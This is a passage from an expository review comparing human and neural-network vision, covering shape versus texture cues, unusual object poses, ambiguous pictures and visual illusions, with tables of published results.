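Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy fell. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey.

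Twenty people and twelve networks labelled 800 photographs in 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of any picture. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
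| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept nearly 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but less than 28% after the finer shuffle. A network that used only small patches of texture should have kept much more of its accuracy after the shuffle, because the patches were still there. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance without changing the basic architecture, although EfficientNet, another convolutional network, still showed it.

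However, the two alterations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also created artificial edges between the pieces. The larger drop in accuracy after the shuffle might therefore come from the greater damage rather than a greater reliance on shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by the amount of detail it contains at different scales and in different directions, and found the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged pictures. In this space they calculated

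J = spread between categories / spread within categories

and then

degradation = 1 − J for altered images / J for intact images.

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and smoothly warped them, instead of shuffling them, to disrupt shape. Degradation is 0 when the categories remain as distinct as before and 1 when their averages no longer differ. At equal degradation, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

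Matching the damage may not have caused the reversal. Before any matching, at one representative strength of each alteration, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Using warping instead of shuffling may therefore explain much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. Blur also affected more than texture, since it weakened both of Jiang and colleagues' measures of shape.

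Jiang and colleagues fitted the scale to 800 images using up to 512 combined features, which is enough to separate categories partly by accidental details. Some of the measured degradation may come from changes to those details rather than from the loss of information that identifies the object. The experiment didn't include people, so it can't show whether human vision would give a different result.

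### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict and suppression results can both be true, because cue-conflict images test which cue determines the answer when shape and texture disagree, while suppression tests how much an observer needs a cue when the rest of the picture is consistent with it.

A network can follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape, yet lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Suppose a network adds up points for each possible answer, and in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur adds three points to "cat" and the outline adds two. If the fur is replaced with elephant skin, "elephant" gets three points and "cat" gets two, so the network always answers "elephant" and its shape bias is 0%. If a filter instead removes the fur's texture from the ordinary photograph, "cat" still gets two points and no other animal gets any, so the network still answers "cat".

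The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper therefore claims more than their experiment can show. They found that networks can still recognise ordinary objects when images lose a moderate amount of texture, but this does not show that the networks have no preference for texture when it conflicts with shape. Geirhos and colleagues showed that preference, but not that networks need texture to recognise ordinary objects. It is still unclear whether convolutional networks need texture more than shape, because the answer changes with the method used to remove each cue.

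The difference between people and older convolutional networks is better established. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, every alteration lowered accuracy more for ResNet-50 with basic training than for people. Disrupting local shape lowered the network's accuracy by far the most.

### Local contours and the arrangement of parts

A network can classify an object by shape using its whole outline or only a few pieces of it, such as a pointed ear. Kim and colleagues found that networks' accuracy at identifying the shapes in cue-conflict images was related to their accuracy on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes. This suggests that shape bias depends more on local contours than on overall form.

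Doshi and colleagues used *visual anagrams* to test whether observers rely on the arrangement of parts. An image-generating model produced 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Since both pictures contain the same pieces, an observer has to use their arrangement to tell the animals apart.

The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs in which the observer names both animals correctly. There were 72 pairs and nine possible answers, so guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a vision-language model with the same transformer design, scored 77.8%, although the two had similar accuracy on ImageNet. A medium-sized version of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, scored 61.1%. The best networks came close to the human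 score.

Stylised training and adversarial training both greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score. Across all 86 networks, the configural score had a correlation of 0.64 with an accuracy-adjusted version of shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

The anagrams look like paintings, and a network can't score without recognising the painted animals as well as using the arrangement of the pieces, so networks that learned from varied web images may have had an advantage. But unfamiliarity with paintings probably doesn't fully explain the differences between networks. Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces produced more similar activity than two pictures of the same animal, even in the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP,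 a vision-language model with a high score, pictures of the same animal produced the more similar activity.

DINOv2's configural score fell sharply when only image patches at most two steps apart could exchange information in one of its middle layers. Blocking the exchange between nearby patches made little difference. DINOv2 therefore depends on connections between distant parts of the picture, as one would expect if it uses their arrangement.

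Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, studied the related ability to join separate fragments into an outline. They replaced the contours of everyday objects with either dots or short lines that follow the direction of the contour, and varied the number of fragments. Fifty people chose among 12 categories after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. With 35% of the fragments, they got about half the answers right, while most networks were barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing.

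In the fitted curves, doubling the number of fragments raised human accuracy by about 20 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of networks without extra training by only about 3 points, and that of networks with a new final layer fitted to 120 fragmented pictures by about 6. Among 1,038 networks with such a layer, accuracy correlated strongly with training set size (0.81). GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any fitting.

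Both people and networks did better with lines than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference *integration bias*, because only the lines show how neighbouring fragments connect. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had barely half the human integration bias. When the researchers trained a smaller ResNet on fragmented pictures, its shape bias rose above the ResNet-50's, but it became slightly less accurate on colour photographs. Learning to join contours can therefore produce a shape bias, but we can't infer from a high shape bias that a network joins contours as people do.

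### Shape bias and human-like errors

Raising a network's shape bias has not been enough to give it human-like errors. Like accuracy, shape bias is an average, so it doesn't show which pictures a network gets wrong.

The low error consistency (κ) between people and standard networks on cue-conflict images is weaker evidence for a difference than it seems, because it may partly be another measure of the networks' texture bias. When the shape counts as the correct answer, a network that follows texture is usually wrong, and the resulting gap in accuracy limits κ. For example, if a person named the shape in 80% of the images and a network in 20%, κ couldn't exceed about 0.12 even if their errors overlapped as much as possible. A higher shape bias can raise this limit, but it doesn't guarantee that κ will rise.

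Training can increase a network's shape bias without making its vision more human-like. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training raised shape preference on the cue-conflict images more than methods designed to raise it. But Geirhos and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes networks worse at handling ordinary distortions.

CLIP comes much closer to people in how it uses the different cues. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the share of accuracy it kept after each alteration was within three percentage points of the human figure. But in Xu and colleagues' comparison of errors, vision-language models, including CLIP, matched people's errors much less closely than people matched each other's.

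## Familiar objects in unusual poses

An overturned chair has the same shape and texture as an upright one, and people name it easily. But photographs of overturned chairs are rare, so neural networks have few examples to learn from. Such photographs can be used to test recognition without degrading the image or introducing conflicting cues.

Rotating a picture on the page keeps the same parts of the object in view. Rotating the object in depth hides some surfaces, reveals others and can make a long object look short. A bus seen from below, for example, shares almost no visible surface with a bus seen from the side.

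### The search for difficult poses

Early comparisons suggested that changes in viewpoint affect networks much as they affect people. In one comparison that Wichmann and Geirhos review, the best network named computer-drawn objects almost as well as people did, even when the objects' orientation varied strongly. *Humans and deep networks largely agree* (2016) found that rotation in depth strongly affected the accuracy of both people and networks.

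In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for poses that make a network fail. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background at random angles, positions and distances. The convolutional network Inception-v3 correctly named 83% of the pictures from common viewpoints, but its median accuracy per object was 3.09% over the random poses.

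That figure reflects distance as well as rotation, because the random poses varied both, and most of the poses that the network classified correctly were close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues also tested rotation alone by starting from correctly classified poses and changing one angle at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause an error.

Two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, since networks that fail on nearly every pose will share most of their failures by chance. Adding the difficult poses to the training set didn't help much, because the networks still failed on other objects of the same categories.

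Later networks did better. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) tested 38 of them and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% on unusual poses. The best network, an EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images, fell by only 14.5%. Neither experiment measured how well people do on the same pictures.

### People and networks on the same objects

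In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used 3D models of 51 everyday objects, shown without a background. They tested the EfficientNet that had done best in the earlier survey with 180 random rotations of each object. They then kept one upright picture of each object, one rotated picture that EfficientNet named correctly and, where there was one, a rotated picture that it got wrong, for a total of 147 pictures.

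Every observer chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed immediately by half a second of flickering coloured noise. Everyone then repeated the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
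|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
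| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

People who could look for as long as they liked recognized rotated objects as well as upright ones. The five image classifiers, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers, lost about a third of their accuracy. Even SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, lost 30 percentage points. All five did well when the same objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures didn't cause the drop.

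The choice of pictures favoured people, since EfficientNet had already failed on almost half of the rotated ones and other networks tend to fail on the same images. Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked separately at the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had named correctly. People were still nearly perfect on these, and the five classifiers averaged 80.0%. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong, the classifiers averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing.

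That check doesn't remove another advantage people had. The wrong name in each pair also came from EfficientNet, and was usually its second choice or its actual mistake. In the pair "stretcher" and "matchstick", for example, a network that relies on the stretcher's thin legs may choose "matchstick", but few people would. Taking the wrong names from mistakes people make when hurried would make the test fairer and might narrow the gap.

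The two Gemini models scored within about two points of people. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, unlike a classifier, can reconsider the picture in light of the two names, as a person can. But the Claude models had the same opportunity and did worse than most of the others. Gemini's training data may have contained more rotated objects, or even these particular ones, since the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about the training to confirm or rule this out.

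### How a shorter look changes the result

With 40 milliseconds to look, people named rotated objects about as accurately as the classifiers did. People also had limited time, usually 200 milliseconds, in the comparisons on distorted photographs, so a network that matches them there may not match them when they have longer to look. On rotated objects, even 150 milliseconds left people about ten points below their best accuracy.

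It is less clear that unusual poses need a special kind of processing. Increasing the time from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised accuracy by 18.6 points on rotated objects and by 7.8 points on upright ones, but the upright objects had little room for improvement. The odds of a correct answer rose at least as much for upright objects (from about 9:1 to 49:1) as for rotated ones (from 2.3:1 to 7.6:1). The extra time may therefore have helped with objects in any pose.

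The difference in accuracy between 150 milliseconds and unlimited time seems more specific to rotated objects, since accuracy on upright ones didn't change. But the unlimited test differed in other ways too. People had already seen the pictures once, the two names were on the screen from the start, and no noise followed the pictures. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier viewing had a negligible effect, but they didn't test this with a new group of people.

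### The errors of hurried people

If people who glimpse a picture briefly see it as a feed-forward network does, they should fail on the same pictures as the network. Ollikka and colleagues compared the five classifiers with the twelve people who had seen each picture for 40 milliseconds. They combined the twelve into four groups of three, so that each group had seen every rotated picture once. Error consistency (κ) was significantly higher among the networks than between networks and people.

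This result agrees in direction with the earlier experiments on distorted photographs, but its size is uncertain. There were only 96 rotated pictures, and Klein and colleagues found wide margins of error for κ even with 400. The statistical test treated 30 pairs of observers as independent, although they came from just five networks and four groups of people. Choosing pictures by whether EfficientNet classified them correctly also makes other networks look more alike, because it mixes pictures that are easy for such networks with pictures that are hard for them. There is good evidence that hurried people don't make the same errors as the networks, but it doesn't establish how much their errors differ.

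Individual pictures suggest what the difference might be. All five networks mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, while most people identified it correctly. All five networks also recognized a jellyfish that looks like a lampshade, but only one in four people did. Ollikka and colleagues infer that hurried people rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on details such as the pattern on the jellyfish. This interpretation fits the shape and texture experiments, but it is based on selected examples. They point out that a proper test would vary the texture of the 3D models while keeping their structure the same.

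### What happens during a longer look

For roughly the first 80 milliseconds after a picture appears, signals travel mostly forward through the ventral stream. Later areas then increasingly send signals back to earlier ones, and a noise image shown after the picture is thought to disrupt this feedback. Seeing a picture for only 40 milliseconds may therefore allow little more than one forward pass, which is all an ordinary classifier performs. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several possible benefits of looking longer.

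The simplest explanation for why more viewing time helps people recognize objects in unusual poses is that it gives them more evidence. Signals from the eye are noisy, and fine detail reaches the brain later than coarse form, so a longer exposure gives a better picture even if the processing stays the same. Feedback within the visual system could also fill in missing features or group parts that belong together. A person with more time can also look at another part of the object or imagine turning it upright, which psychologists call *mental rotation*.

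Eye movements can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because people need longer than that to shift their gaze and use what they see. They could explain some of the later improvement. An experimenter could check by tracking the eyes and comparing people who look around freely with people who hold their gaze still.

It is harder to tell whether extra time helps by allowing feedback or by adding evidence. One test would be to show a picture for 40 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen instead of noise. The eye would receive little more information, but feedback could continue, so a large gain in accuracy would favour the feedback explanation. Another test would use blurred upright objects that people name as poorly as rotated ones after 40 milliseconds. If extra time only adds evidence, accuracy should improve by similar amounts for both sets.

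The psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur reported in 1985 that people take longer to name sketches of everyday objects the further the objects are turned from upright. People could be rotating the objects in their heads, or an unfamiliar view may provide weaker evidence, which takes longer to accumulate. The networks in Abbas and Deny's survey did worst when objects were turned 90 degrees, not when they were upside down. Nobody has yet measured whether hurried people also do worst at 90 degrees, and the comparison with people can't show this because it used random rotations.

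Mentally rotating the object would not be enough for some views. People under time pressure often failed to recognise an object when its long axis pointed towards them, as with a violin seen from one end, or when a distinctive part, such as a watch face, was out of sight. To imagine the usual view, they would have to fill in surfaces that the picture doesn't show.

Adding feedback to a network may not be enough to reproduce whatever people do to recognize objects in unusual poses. Feedback didn't make CORnet-S's errors on cue-conflict images more like people's, though those images didn't involve unusual poses.

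### Extra computation at test time

An ordinary classifier takes the same number of steps for every picture, so it can't benefit from more viewing time. But programmers can add a search before it answers. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes one such program, which turns each picture upright before classifying it. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, a vision transformer with this step scored 97.4% on upright pictures and 96.0% on randomly rotated ones. Training on rotated copies instead gave 96.3% and 93.7%. The pictures were rotated only within the image plane, which the program can undo without any information about hidden surfaces.

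Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, moved the search for a matching orientation inside the network. Their network turns its internal representation of a handwritten digit in steps of 36 degrees, compares each version with stored upright examples, and classifies the digit by the best match. The method loosely resembles mental rotation. The network was trained on digits turned by at most 72 degrees, but its accuracy stayed nearly constant through the full circle, while a similar network without the search became much less accurate. Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has shown such methods to work for unfamiliar views in large, realistic collections of images.

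Many current multimodal models can also spend more time on a question by writing out intermediate reasoning, but tests of whether this helps with rotation have given mixed results. In *RotBench* (2025), step-by-step reasoning consistently helped models recognise that a photograph was upside down, but didn't reliably help with photographs lying on their side. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on opticians' charts. Grok read symbols in three of the four orientations with 54% to 64% accuracy in its fast mode, and with at least 95.6% when it reasoned for longer. *4MT-VLM* (2026) used a harder task, recognising a landscape of four peaks from a new viewpoint, and reports 22.5% accuracy with an instruction to rotate the scene mentally and 17.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

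None of these tests requires a model to name a rotated object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source vision-language models could usually tell whether an object had turned (84.2%), but they scored 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks that required judging how far, where guessing gives 33.3%. People scored 93.3% and 88.9% on those two tasks. A model could do badly on them and still recognise the object, since naming a chair doesn't require knowing its angle. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2024 naming test on the models of 2026, so it is uncertain whether the gap between people and models persists. Gemini had already closed most of it on that test.

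A feed-forward network can also match people across viewpoints if it learns from different data. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a transformer trained to predict depth and camera position from several pictures of the same scene. Children also see a small number of objects from many sides. In the test, observers pick the odd one out of three pictures, two of which show the same object from different viewpoints. On a scale where 0% is guessing, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5%, though the researchers had to read out its answers by a different method.

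Much the same comparisons were difficult for VGGT and for people. People were right 63.0% of the time on the comparisons where VGGT was least confident, and 92.5% of the time on those where it was most confident. The layer at which VGGT's answer became correct and stayed correct predicted how long people took to respond. Reaction times like these therefore don't have to come from feedback, because later layers of a deep network can do some of the processing that a brain might do by reusing the same areas.

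Matching two views of an object on the screen is easier in one respect than naming it, because the observer doesn't need to remember what such objects usually look like. VGGT also does not handle every change of view. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) found that VGGT and similar networks estimate camera positions less accurately when some of the photographs are stored sideways.

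## Ambiguous pictures and visual illusions

Some pictures have no single correct answer, unlike a picture of an overturned chair, which still shows a chair. The most famous is a drawing that looks like either a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. If 60 of 100 people answer "duck" and 40 answer "rabbit", neither group is wrong. Researchers can't use error consistency here because there are no errors to count. They can only compare how people's answers divide with how a network divides its probability between the two animals.

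### Comparing distributions of answers

The usual measure is *cross-entropy*. If p is the share of people who gave an answer and q is the probability the network gave it, then

cross-entropy = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + ...),

with one term for each possible answer. Lower values mean a better match. The table compares four invented networks with the 60 people who said "duck" and the 40 who said "rabbit".

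| Network's probability for "duck" | Probability for "rabbit" | Cross-entropy with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The networks in the top two rows both choose "duck", the majority answer, but only the second divides its probability as people divide their answers. Its cross-entropy of 0.67 is the lowest any network could reach on this picture. The last network prefers "rabbit" but still does much better than the confident first network, because cross-entropy rises steeply when a network gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. A network that is unsure about everything can therefore do well on ambiguous pictures, so detecting such a network also requires pictures on which people agree.

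A 60/40 split among 100 people could mean that 60 always see a duck and 40 always see a rabbit, or that each person sees a duck 60% of the time. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if each person answers only once. The split is also only an estimate. With 50 answers, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Training on human disagreement

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured how much people disagree when they label ordinary photographs. About 2,570 people labelled the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They gave 511,400 answers, or roughly 51 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how many people chose each category for each picture.

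These pictures have a correct answer, unlike the duck-rabbit, but people disagree because the images are too small to show it clearly. About 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the disagreement. Greater accuracy didn't make a network's uncertainty more like people's. Shake-Shake, the most advanced of eight convolutional networks in the study, wasn't among the three that matched people best.

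Peterson and colleagues then trained each of the eight designs twice, once on the correct labels and once on the human answers. If 70% of people had called a picture a cat and 30% a dog, the network's targets were 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for dog instead of 1 and 0. Training on the human answers raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet-Far, a set of less familiar pictures in which zebras count as horses and gazelles as deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

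Peterson and colleagues conclude that human labels help more as the test pictures become less familiar. The gain in accuracy does grow in percentage points, but the labels removed about 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and only 4% on ImageNet-Far. Cross-entropy, measured here against the correct label, supports the conclusion better. It fell by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. The main benefit was that the networks were less confident when they were wrong.

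Any method that spreads the target over several labels might reduce overconfidence, even if the numbers don't come from people, so the researchers compared several alternatives. They used networks already trained on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures. One alternative gave every picture in a category the same target, the average of the human answers for that category. Targets specific to each picture produced the closest match to people, but their advantage on new pictures was less clear.

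The cross-entropy between the network PyramidNet and people was 0.51 after further training on correct labels, 0.36 with category averages and 0.28 with picture-specific targets. On a new set of similar photographs, scored against the correct labels, the values were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.35. Several other networks did slightly better with the picture-specific targets. Much of the practical gain may therefore come from learning which categories people tend to confuse rather than which particular pictures they find ambiguous.

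Human labels also gave some protection against the kind of altered images used in adversarial training. After a simple attack, five of the eight networks were more accurate with human labels than with ordinary ones. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human ones.

### Images on a network's decision boundary

People agree about most photographs, so it takes many answers to find the few they disagree about. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead generated images that people were likely to disagree about. They started from a network's *decision boundary*, the set of images at which its answer changes from one category to another, and tested whether people disagreed about those images.

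Researchers used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture step by step, to produce handwritten digits. At each step, a second program adjusted the picture either to make a single network give equal probability to two digits, such as 3 and 7, or to make one network confidently classify it as a 3 and another as a 7. The diffusion model kept the pictures looking like handwriting, whereas images made without one are often so noisy that people can only guess what they show.

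Wei and colleagues excluded participants who had failed too many check questions, which left 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures. An appendix gives slightly different totals. For about 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. Participants disagreed to some extent on more than half of the pictures.

This second result is weaker than it sounds, because each picture received only about six answers. One careless answer is enough to create disagreement, and can even be enough to meet the researchers' criterion for success, which is that each intended digit receives at least 10% of the answers. Participants could get up to 30% of the check questions wrong and remain in the sample.

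Carelessness can't explain the whole result, however, because it should have affected all pairs of digits about equally. The success rate was above 35% for pictures between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9, but below 3% for those between 1 and 8 or between 7 and 8. Networks therefore share some boundaries with people, mostly between digits that look alike, but an image on a network's boundary between 7 and 8 rarely divides people between those two digits.

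At first, the networks' uncertainty correlated poorly with how much people disagreed. For a small VGG network, the correlation was 0.08. After further training on the human answers, it rose to 0.74 on pictures not used in that training. The initial correlation may have been low partly because the procedure had selected pictures based on the networks' uncertainty.

Wei and colleagues also found evidence that people differ in lasting ways. They adjusted a separate copy of the network to each person's answers, which improved its predictions of that person's other answers in 241 of 246 cases. This wouldn't happen if disagreement came only from momentary lapses. In a second experiment, they used these personal networks to make pictures that should lead one person to answer, say, 3 and another 7. When two people split between the intended digits, they did so in the predicted direction about 12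 percentage points more often than on the original pictures. It's unclear whether these people saw the digits differently or just preferred different answers when unsure.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the method to facial expressions, with 66 people and 1,678 generated faces. These faces are closer to the duck-rabbit than the digits are, because they don't show a real person's emotion and so have no hidden correct label of the kind CIFAR-10H images have.

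### Bistable figures and misleading first impressions

The duck-rabbit is a *bistable* figure. A person who keeps looking at it usually sees one animal, then the other, but not both at once. An ordinary classifier processes the image in a single forward pass, so its output doesn't alternate. Researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to "duck" and "rabbit" with the share of people who report each animal first, but not with how long each impression lasts.

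A vision-language model asked repeatedly what the duck-rabbit drawing shows can give different answers, because there is some randomness in its choice of words. If it answers "duck" in 60 of 100 attempts, it may have recognised the famous drawing and learned from text that both answers are acceptable, rather than formed two competing interpretations of the picture. Newly drawn ambiguous figures would make recognition less likely. A fair comparison with people would also need repeated answers from each person, to separate those who alternate between the two animals from those who always see the same one.

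Some photographs mislead people only at first. Dayanandan, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Thinking and Logical Processing*, collected 1,000 of them, including one in which a shadow looks like a woman's skirt. Because these pictures have a correct interpretation, researchers can check whether a model makes the same mistake people make at first. Dayanandan and colleagues report that programs trained to outline objects made similar mistakes. Multimodal language models avoided many of these errors but had improved less on pictures that require reasoning, for example about small differences in size.

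### Seeing an illusion or knowing about it

In a visual illusion, the physical facts are clear, but people see something different. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, has two lines of equal length, but the line that ends in ordinary arrowheads looks shorter than the one that ends in reversed arrowheads. The lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

A vision-language model shown the Müller-Lyer illusion may report that one line looks longer because the arrowheads affect how it processes length, or because it recognises the figure and recalls what people say about it. The textbook description includes both the apparent difference in length and the fact that the lines are equal, so a model that recalls it can appear to be fooled by the illusion or to judge the lines correctly, depending on the question.

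In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) exposed this kind of recall by altering famous illusions so that they were no longer illusions. His pictures included an ordinary duck, lines that really were crooked, and circles that really differed in size. Many vision-language models of the time still treated them as illusions. A person who has read about illusions might also suspect a trick, but can usually see that the circles differ in size.

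In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 27 illusions and 15 models from 2025. They changed each figure to reverse the correct answer, for example from "the same size" to "different sizes". They also made versions of the original and changed figures without the parts that cause the illusion. A model counted as correct only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly.

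On the original illusions, GPT-5 was correct 91.7% of the time. On the altered ones, it was correct 4.5% of the time. An average over both would be 48%, which looks like guessing but hides two opposite results. Without the illusion-causing parts, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. Sun and colleagues divide the two drops:

(91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) = about 2.

The change reduced accuracy about twice as much when the picture looked like a famous illusion as when it didn't. The researchers attribute this to memory overriding what is in the picture. Memory can't be the only cause, because GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the real differences when the rest of the illusion was removed.

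The ratio was 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.13 for the smallest Qwen model. Sun and colleagues interpret ratios below 1 as a sign of weak visual processing. A low ratio does not mean that a model sees illusions as people do. The smallest Qwen model also gave the same answer to opposite questions about 47% of the time, so it may not have understood the questions.

### Tests on newer models

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning mode off and on. He made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, leaving out bistable figures because they have no single correct answer. Some drawings reversed the parts that cause the illusion, so the other line should look longer, and control drawings removed or neutralised those parts.

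Each model answered questions about how the picture looked and about what was physically true. Some questions first named the illusion, stated the correct answer or gave a false one. For illusions with two sides, such as the Müller-Lyer figure, Watanabe calculated

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side.

The calculation combines normal and reversed drawings, so a model that always answers "top" gets 0.5. In the table, "illusion answers" are answers that match what people typically report. The last two columns cover questions that stated the truth before asking about appearance. D for Sonnet without reasoning is the average of Watanabe's figures for the individual illusions.

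| Model and reasoning mode | Illusion answers about physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after the truth | D, after the truth | Illusions with a picture-driven effect, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5, on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5, off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5, on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 |

Like people, the models continued to report illusions after learning the truth. The wording encouraged this, because "Even so, which line looks longer?" implies that one of them does. D is more informative. It shows that Sonnet's answers, and those of Haiku with reasoning, usually followed the arrowheads or their equivalent when these changed sides. Haiku without reasoning gave many illusion answers, but they hardly depended on the picture.

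Reversing the drawing rules out a memorised answer such as "the top line", but a model could still answer correctly every time by identifying the line with reversed arrowheads and applying a memorised rule that people see such lines as longer. This would not require any distortion of length. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't separate perception from learned descriptions of how such figures look. Haiku's large improvement with reasoning fits the use of a rule, although Sonnet did nearly as well without reasoning.

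For several figures, the models responded to the type of picture rather than to the illusion. The Ouchi pattern appears to shimmer because its parts have different orientations. The models still reported movement in nearly all control drawings, where all the parts had the same orientation. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle that isn't drawn, because notched discs seem to mark its corners. Sonnet reported a triangle more often when the notches faced outwards, an arrangement in which people shouldn't see one.

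The near-perfect answers about physical facts are also hard to interpret. Watanabe shows that the models could usually detect a real difference of 10%, but tested this only on drawings without the parts that cause the illusion. In the illusions with two sides, the things compared were always equal, so a model that recognised the illusion and recalled "they are really the same" would get the physical question right without comparing anything. GPT-5 seems to have done this on Sun and colleagues' original figures.

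Adding real differences to the illusions could address both problems. In the Müller-Lyer figure, an experimenter could gradually lengthen the line that looks shorter until an observer judges the two equal. The extra length measures the strength of the illusion, which researchers could compare between people and models. A rule about which line looks longer doesn't give that length. Watanabe collected no human answers, so his results show only whether the direction of each illusion matches earlier research on people.

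### Whether models should reproduce illusions

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that a good model of human vision need not reproduce human illusions. They point out that every model leaves something out, and that nobody knows whether most illusions reveal something essential about vision or are harmless quirks. If a model had to reproduce illusions simply because people have them, it would have to reproduce everything else about human vision too.

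Studies haven't settled which illusions matter when judging a network as a model of human vision. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues' review, small networks reproduced some brightness and colour illusions but not one in which a gradual change of shade misleads people. More advanced networks did the reverse. These results don't establish which kind of network is the better model unless researchers can explain why some illusions should count more than others.

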